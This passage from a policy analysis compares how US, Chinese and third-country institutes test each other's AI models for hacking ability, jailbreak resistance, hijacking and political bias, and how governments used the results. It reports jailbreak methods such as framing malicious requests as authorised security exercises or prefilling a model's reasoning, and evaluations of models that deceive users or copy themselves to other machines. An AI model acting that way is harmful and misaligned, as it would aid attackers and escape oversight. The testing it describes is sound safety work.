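| 6 | 1500 | 1100 | 800 | 14 months | 8 months |

China's ability relative to America's would not have changed, but an official in Washington who saw only the measured lag would conclude that China was falling behind fast, perhaps because export controls on chips were working.

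The October draft would hold back some kinds of model more than others, rather than cap scores at a clear level. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, it would ban exporting models trained on what China classifies as core data, and exporting certain technology for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Published models could therefore become a particularly poor guide to Chinese hacking ability, which is what foreign governments test them for most.

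For a few months the error might shrink instead. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, since the controls would not apply to weights already public. A rush of releases would bring the best published models closer to the best private ones. It could also look like sudden Chinese progress on a chart of the lag.

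## Which states can test whose models

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, while American companies publish few of theirs. CAISI can therefore examine China's AI much more closely than a Chinese laboratory can examine America's, which is more advanced.

### What each side can reach

Chinese testers can download OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma models and Muse Glimmer, which Meta published in August 2026. They have all the advantages in testing these models that CAISI has in testing GLM-5.2.

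American open-weight models are a poor guide to the best American AI. DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on most of the benchmarks in CAISI's 2025 scores, so a Chinese official who judged American AI by gpt-oss would have concluded that China was ahead.

According to Tech Policy Press, US companies keep even their trailing models closed, while China apparently shares its best. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with Chinese ones on price and performance. The committee recommends building one to reduce American dependence on China, but this would also give Chinese testers a strong American model to download and test.

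Chinese testers need an account to use closed American models, and American companies restrict who can have one. OpenAI blocked API access from China in July 2024. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would also refuse companies more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. Despite these restrictions, a laboratory in Shanghai tested both companies' models in the winter of 2025–26, and US intelligence agencies accuse Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models.

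A Chinese tester who gets access to any of the strongest American models has to send every question to an American company, cannot switch off the company's filters and could lose the account halfway through testing. CAISI and UK AISI had a milder version of this problem with Kimi K3, when the hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests before the weights came out.

| Tester | Chinese open-weight models | American open-weight models | American closed models |
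|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Download | Download | Through cloud services, with external filters off for some tests |
| Chinese laboratories | Download | Download | Through a service, if they can get access |
| Most other countries' testers | Download | Download | Through the public service, with filters on |

The imbalance could shrink if China releases fewer models with open weights. The Jamestown Foundation expects that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" of open-weight models to balance their risks. But Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, judged in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2026) that the export controls proposed in October were "not the end of open weight".

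The models that seem to worry Beijing most are closed. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude and GPT as examples of how AI could make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

Chinese officials can learn something about American models from CAISI's reports, which list American scores next to Chinese ones. CAISI tests the American models' capabilities on versions without external filters, which a Chinese tester cannot ordinarily use. But the figures come from a rival government, and the Commerce Secretary has used CAISI's results to boast that American AI "dominates", so Chinese officials have a reason to suspect exaggeration. They may trust a Chinese laboratory's results more, even if the laboratory had worse access to the models.

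### Chinese tests of American models

The most detailed Chinese comparison comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight Chinese models and five American ones, although not every model took every test. Four of the American models were closed (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), and the fifth, Gemma 3, was open-weight. Two of the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3-max and ByteDance's Doubao, were also closed.

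For hacking, the laboratory used PACEbench, a set of 32 simulated environments:

- 17 have a single machine with one known flaw
- 7 have several machines, most of them mixing vulnerable and secure ones
- 5 require the attacker to break into one machine to reach the next
- 3 protect the vulnerable program with a firewall

The second and fourth kinds address a weakness of many Western tests. A capture-the-flag puzzle always has a flaw to find, and nobody defends the network in "The Last Ones". In PACEbench, a model can waste effort on a secure machine or face a working firewall.

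Each model had five attempts at each task, with at most 80 steps on the single machines and 150 elsewhere. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, with the single machines and the firewalls weighted at 20 percent each and the other two groups at 30 percent each.

| Model | Country | Single-machine tasks solved (of 17) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 10 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 7 | 0.280 |
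| Qwen3-max | China | 6 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | China | 6 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 7 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 8 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | China | 6 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | China | 5 | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | China | 4 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 | US | 1 | 0.012 |

Claude and GPT-5.2 scored clearly higher than the other models, but three Chinese models scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro, and Grok-4 came last. By these results, only two American companies led in hacking at the time. No model completed the hardest chain of attacks.

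Liu and colleagues write that no model got past any of the firewalls, but their table lists one success in three for Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. If the text is right, Claude's score falls to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's to about 0.21, which still leaves both ahead of Qwen3-max.

Filters might also have affected the ranking. Unlike CAISI, the Shanghai laboratory may have tested the American models with their external filters on, which could have blocked some attacks and lowered the models' scores. The two leading American models would then be further ahead than the table shows, and Grok-4's score might be a poor measure of its skill.

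CAISI presents a high hacking score as an American lead in its charts, while Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai laboratory treat it as a risk, so Claude's first place makes it the most dangerous model in their table. They do not compare the two countries or declare a winner, and they call AI safety "a global public good". By contrast, NIST's announcement of CAISI's first DeepSeek report opened with a minister celebrating American dominance. CAISI's later reports are closer in tone to the Shanghai paper, though they still sort models by country.

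The laboratory has also covered a broader range of subjects than CAISI. It tested whether models deceive their users, persuade other models to change their opinions, or copy themselves to other machines, while CAISI's published tests of Chinese models have concentrated on ability, hacking, hijacking and refusals. The laboratory studied defence too, by having one AI agent attack a program and another repair it over several rounds. A repair counted only if the attack stopped working and the program still ran.

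Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that describes itself as an independent social enterprise, also compares models from both countries. Its monitoring platform covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In the platform's first results, in 2025, only the American Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 on a test with 31 jailbreaking methods. This was similar to the conclusion of CAISI, which also found American models harder to jailbreak. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

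Concordia AI does not appear to be an arm of the state, but it works closely with Chinese developers. It wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Z.ai, and DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek and Concordia AI agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and Concordia AI says that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. These terms protect the results from the most obvious kinds of pressure, but a tester that wants more commissions may still hesitate to embarrass a client.

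### A Chinese ministry's think tank tests Chinese models

The closest Chinese counterpart to CAISI may be the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Its best-documented tests include no American models. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter, reports that CAICT tested 15 open coding models in July 2025. Nine were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek.

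CAICT rated two of the models high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". In tests of requests for malicious code, people without expertise got working attack code from the models in 32.7 percent of attempts, AI Safety in China reported. In 9.5 percent, the code could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced prompt attacks.

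CAICT released its ratings two months before CAISI published its first DeepSeek report. The two bodies used different tests, so their figures are not comparable, but both found that Chinese models would often help with hacking. This makes it harder to dismiss CAISI's finding as American propaganda.

CAISI and CAICT differ more in how they treat developers. CAISI tests companies' models without asking them and names the companies in its headlines. CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for its 2026 evaluations and plans to issue certificates and publish results. ChinAI notes, however, that CAICT has anonymised most of the results it has reported so far. Anonymity gives developers less to fear from taking part, but it means buyers could learn that some models are weak without learning which ones.

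CAICT says foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests check compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. This focus on domestic compliance gives it little reason to test American models that Chinese consumers are not supposed to use. Because the criteria differ, the same model can also fail both countries' tests for opposite reasons. CAISI faulted DeepSeek's models for repeating the Chinese Communist Party's line. CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group found that 6 percent of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 touched on "sensitive categories", and called this a new content security risk.

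### Tests by third countries

A government outside the two rivals can download Chinese weights as easily as CAISI can. Japan's AI Safety Institute measured the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and its score for GLM-5.2 almost matched CAISI's. Other governments, including Sweden's and Estonia's, have tested political content. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* mentions that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found DeepSeek R1 distorting facts about the Baltic states.

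Many official reviews of Chinese AI have examined apps rather than the underlying models. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app over its handling of personal data. That decision did not concern the downloadable weights, and an app with excellent privacy rules could still use a model that is easy to hijack. In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau inspected five Chinese AI apps for both data collection and political content, but it too was reviewing finished products.

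Perhaps few governments can do more. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference study of 24 countries, found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Setting up an office is easier than finding the processors and staff to test a model with trillions of parameters.

### Whether a joint test is more convincing

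A former State Department official who worked on AI diplomacy argues in Just Security that joint tests with close allies would make restrictions on Chinese models much harder for Beijing to dismiss as American protectionism. He cites the Kimi K3 assessment as an example. K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own UK AISI assessment, and he says the institute's publications had covered only American systems until 2026. That record makes it difficult to accuse the institute of singling out China.

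The partnership improved the evidence as well as how it looked, because the British also contributed their own test, "The Last Ones". It showed that K3 could sometimes complete a whole attack, which ExploitBench, the only other test in the report, would not have shown.

The partnership explains the report's speed and restraint less well. The two institutes published a week after K3's release. The former official contrasts this with R1, which he says he saw CAISI test within a week, only for the results to go unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. But CAISI published its V4 Pro evaluation just as quickly without a partner, and it had stopped talking about adversaries long before the joint report.

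Britain is not neutral either, since it is a close American ally, its ministers have spoken of keeping democracies ahead in AI, and its institute shares testing software with CAISI. The argument for joint tests may itself make Beijing more suspicious, because its author wants the results to support bans on hosting Chinese models in the United States. He also writes that no Chinese model would come close to meeting his proposed safety standards, although GLM-5.2 had done well in CAISI's hijacking tests. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that the allies were gathering evidence for a decision they had already made. Britain's name on a report will probably persuade other American allies more than it persuades Beijing.

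The same article suggests extending this work through a network of ten governments, including the American and British ones, that already share AI testing methods. China is not a member, and Chinese experts have proposed wider arrangements. In 2025 a World Internet Conference committee complained that only a small group of countries took part in cross-border tests of advanced models, and proposed a framework centred on the United Nations. The conference's 2026 report, led by Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, calls for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate testing programme at Zeng's institute. But China's internet regulator organises the conference, so Washington is likely to distrust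 a test under the conference's name, much as Beijing distrusts American tests.

Outside testers matter more for closed American models than for open-weight ones. A sceptical government can download open weights and repeat the public tests, but Chinese laboratories cannot test the closed American models on equal terms. UK AISI has tested those closed models with their external filters off and could publish more of its findings, though Beijing would have to trust an American ally.

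A test result is easier to believe when it is inconvenient for the tester. The Shanghai laboratory ranked two American models above every Chinese model it tested for hacking, and CAISI published GLM-5.2's good results on hijacking. Both findings are credible without a foreign partner.

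## What governments and developers did with the results

If the tests mainly serve rivalry, one would expect Washington to have used them to keep Chinese models out of American systems. If they reassure people, the American debate should have calmed as the measurements accumulated. If they alarm people, governments should have improved their defences and developers should have become more careful about what they publish. Washington has restricted Chinese models, and one Chinese developer has delayed a release, but several of these decisions began before the tests or had other causes.

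### Restrictions on DeepSeek

American restrictions on DeepSeek began before CAISI tested its models. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), the executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia had restricted its use by mid-February 2025, a month after R1's release, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas had proposed keeping DeepSeek and other Chinese models off state devices. In April, the House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of passing Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party and slanting information towards the party's propaganda, The Washington Times (2025) reported. CAISI published its first figures on slanted answers five months later.

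The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further on 24 July 2026, when it ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. It did not make the order public until October. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* says the department's reasons include DeepSeek's storage of user data in China and the transmission of prompts to Chinese servers. DHS also cited flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). These reasons can't have come from CAISI's tests, because CAISI ran downloaded weights on servers it controlled. DHS added that the models could give biased or harmful answers, which CAISI had measured, so the tests may have played a small part.

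The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models, including those that can run entirely on American servers, where the worry about data reaching China does not apply. Many contractors that find such a product in their federal work have three business days to report it, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

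CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that DeepSeek is the only developer DHS named. A week before the order, CAISI had published results in which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored higher on hacking puzzles than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. If test results had driven the decision, DHS would have had at least as much reason to name Z.ai. However, a procurement review already under way could hardly have added a company in a week.

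### The House report of November 2026

The House inquiry into Chinese open-weight models also began before most of the 2026 tests. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on China, announced it on 29 April. The White House had accused China of industrial-scale distillation a week earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. CAISI published its evaluation of V4 Pro in May.

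The committees released their report on 20 November. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee reached five findings:

- American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
- Low cost, customisation and near-frontier performance attract these businesses, and no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance.
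- Much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply the data that trains Chinese ones.
- Beijing promotes open weights deliberately, to make other countries dependent, and Chinese developers have begun to charge for what they used to give away.
- The risks grow as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how they behave.

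The last of these relies most on government tests. In their foreword, the chairmen cite NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released, and Anthropic's comparison of it with Mythos Preview. They conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind the American frontier" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity.

CAISI's estimate that the lag is about four months supports that conclusion for hacking, but Barry's estimate and Irregular's results suggest a lag of six months or more. The chairmen also refer to critical "areas", in the plural, while the published measurements that show a shorter lag cover only hacking.

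The chairmen treat a series of hacks of South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October as an early warning. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. Earlier in the year, CAISI and UK AISI had both found DeepSeek's V4 Pro weaker at hacking than GLM-5.2. If the reports are right, the attacks support Saxe's argument that criminals do not need the most capable model.

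Tom Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the security case "a bit handwavy", because any AI system might have problems that are hard to detect, wherever it comes from. The chairmen have some reason to trust a high hacking score more than a clean security test, because a successful attack proves that a model has that ability, while a test that finds no hidden behaviour may have missed the trigger. But by this reasoning no test could ever clear a Chinese model, and American models would deserve the same suspicion.

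The report has 12 recommendations. The first group would create a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and "lawful access" to leading American models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Such access sounds like distillation with the owner's permission. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairmen would also ban Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. The other recommendations concern chip controls, penalties for distillation, threat information and work with allies.

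*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) mentions two more recommendations that would help buyers find out what they are using: an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. CAISI would be the obvious body to evaluate the models, but it is small and had stopped publishing research by the month the committees made the recommendation.

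The rivalry view explains much of this programme. The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to remove, and their remedies would mostly replace one country's products with another's. Concern about criminals would lead to different priorities, because a ban could keep a hijackable model out of a federal office but would not stop anyone from downloading the same weights to attack a bank in Seoul.

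### Distillation as another explanation of the lag

CAISI's tests measure how far Chinese models are behind US models, but don't show how they came so close. The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI gave their explanation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

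The agencies describe how the companies get around American restrictions. Chinese developers send their questions through proxies known as transfer stations, which hide where the requests come from. Teams share premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and software switches to another route when a provider blocks one. The developers collect the models' written reasoning as well as the final answers, so they can train their own models on the steps. The agencies say this greatly shortens development and makes it cheaper. They call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

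If they are right, the four-month lag reflects how fast Chinese companies can copy more than how well they could do alone. Distillation alone could bring a company close to the frontier but not past it, because the American model has to exist first. Blocking the accounts should then lengthen the lag. CAISI's scores cannot be used to check this, because a model gets the same score however it was trained.

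The advisory does not establish how much of the progress came from distillation, and some of its details are puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, though anyone can download that model.

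Distillation is also a less obvious explanation for hacking ability, where the measured lag is shortest. Kumari points out that only vetted users can access some of the American models that CAISI compared with GLM-5.3. Z.ai would have had trouble querying those models at scale, and the filters on public models block some of the relevant answers. But the agencies say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, which could have improved its model's programming and, indirectly, its hacking.

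The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, which could make Chinese testing of American models harder. A safety laboratory in Shanghai that sends thousands of test questions through an intermediary would look much like a distiller, and it might not know that the answers it was scoring had been changed.

### How large a lead would be enough

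Repeated measurements of an American lead have not reassured people in Washington. Nobody there could tell Qian how large a lead would be enough, but several people said tighter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. She writes that, judging by the policies, their implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better.

She describes a set of beliefs that people can hold whatever the benchmark results are. Some concern what goes into AI. People point to China's large supply of engineers, but of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. People also point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that Chinese companies lack. Other beliefs concern what happens after a model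 is built, such as how widely businesses use it. Someone who accepts that American models are ahead can still argue that China is winning at something else, and that the United States therefore must not lose its one advantage.

The House report fits this description well. The chairmen dispute the six-month lead in only part of their argument, and most of their findings are about price, adoption and dependence, which no capability test could settle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks on the day the report came out are another example. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that China was probably many years behind in chips and supported the new limits on Chinese access to them. He called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models but did not say how large that lead had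 to be.

Still, the worry depends on the evidence more than Qian suggests. She cites Epoch AI's capability index as evidence that China is nowhere close to catching up in general ability. But on the same index, the leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are about four months behind on average, which another reader could reasonably call close. The lag in hacking has probably shortened too. A clear target would help distinguish people who are responding to such changes from those whom no result would satisfy.

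### Whether businesses kept adopting Chinese models

American businesses seem to have paid little attention to warnings about Chinese models. Uren reports that in August 2026, 60 percent of American requests on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This was almost a year after CAISI's harsh report on DeepSeek. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of American business, but its records exclude companies that run downloaded models themselves.

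The House committees obtained details from three such adopters. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. Chinese models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one model, which is part of a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer.

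Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", a political reason rather than a technical one. It may also have a commercial reason, since SpaceX, which has its own Grok models, bought the company in August.

CAISI's published tests would have been of limited use to these companies. They cover models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai but not Alibaba's Qwen, and CAISI tested the versions of Kimi before and after K2.5 but not K2.5 itself. DoorDash did take precautions against agent hijacking, a weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek's models. It told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, which limits the damage from a hijacked agent and is a precaution a careful company would also take with an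 American model.

All three companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. The committees report that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. CAISI made a more careful comparison between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found a much smaller difference in cost. The 30-fold figure therefore probably compares cheap Chinese models with the most expensive American ones, which many customers do not need. A buyer who read CAISI's evaluation might have found a cheap American service good enough, but could not have run it on their own machines.

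The tests may still have had an effect. Adoption might have grown faster without them, and OpenRouter's figures would not show a cautious bank that decided against DeepSeek in 2025. But if the US government hoped that unfavourable results would drive American companies away from Chinese models in general, that had not happened by the autumn of 2026.

### Z.ai's delay

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks from 14 August. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company wanted to finish safety evaluations and strengthen the model's safeguards. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive attack features for vetted security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying an open release.

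The timing is consistent with foreign influence on Z.ai. Four weeks earlier, CAISI had reported that GLM-5.2 never refused hacking work presented as an ordinary technical task. Z.ai had published no hacking scores for that model, but it published several for GLM-5.3, including results on ExploitBench, the benchmark that CAISI had used. *GLM-5.3*, the company's description of the model, also gives ExploitBench scores of 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and 32.2 percent for Kimi K3. Rounded, these match the figures that CAISI and UK AISI had published in July. Z.ai may have taken them from the two institutes, or from a source that all three used.

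This suggests that Z.ai was following the same measurements as the foreign testers, but it is weak evidence that those testers caused the delay. ExploitBench is public, and good scores on it are useful advertising for a company that sells a security product. Z.ai attributed its caution to its own discovery of the model's abilities. Its plan to give vetted partners access first also resembles what Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, while CAISI's assessment contained measurements but no proposal for how to release a model.

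Z.ai also did not clearly fix the problem CAISI had found. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request in Anthropic's tests, but helped 64 percent of the time when the request was presented as part of an authorised security exercise. When the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning for it, the figure rose to 92 percent. The two extra weeks may have improved the safeguards in ways these tests did not measure, but could not have made them permanent. Several developers published altered versions of the model within days of its launch.

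Z.ai did not exaggerate its warning. It reported a score of 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, and CAISI's later result was about 61 percent. The two tests used different settings, but a developer trying to promote its model by alarming people would have been unlikely to report the lower score.

Moonshot is a better case for judging whether a foreign test can change a release. The British and American institutes published their warning about Kimi K3, and Moonshot still released the weights four days later.

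### Beijing's replies

Chinese officials do not seem to have replied publicly to the 2026 test results, though they have responded to related accusations and restrictions. The foreign ministry rejected the distillation advisory in September, and in November the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against new American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Officials may simply have seen no need to answer the test results, since a benchmark score does less immediate harm to China than a ban on chips.

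Chinese officials were already discussing limits on exporting model weights in July, partly because of Anthropic's Mythos. The commerce ministry's draft on such exports came in October, a month after CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, but Anthropic's announcement of Mythos may have influenced Beijing more than any American test of a Chinese model.

### The US–China dialogue

The two governments began talks while these arguments continued. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during economic consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two leaders also agreed to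 set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents.

Shortly before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* also reports that the talks aimed to share testing practices. Bessent was describing an exchange of methods, and there is no public sign that either side has raised CAISI's results, or a Chinese laboratory's, in the talks.

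Exchanging methods could still be useful. The Japanese institute might have avoided its faulty first test of GLM-5.3 if it had talked to Z.ai's engineers. Testing before release would be a large change for CAISI, which would need consent from the developer, and probably from the Chinese government, to run an unpublished Chinese model on its own machines.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No test of a downloaded model could show whether either army keeps that promise. According to the Chinese account, there would also be more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Xi called for coordination to prevent security risks, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos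 EUA*. Officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

Washington's other decisions that week favoured competition with China. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips, including chips they rent in data centres abroad. The House committees published their report on 20 November, the day after the summit. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.
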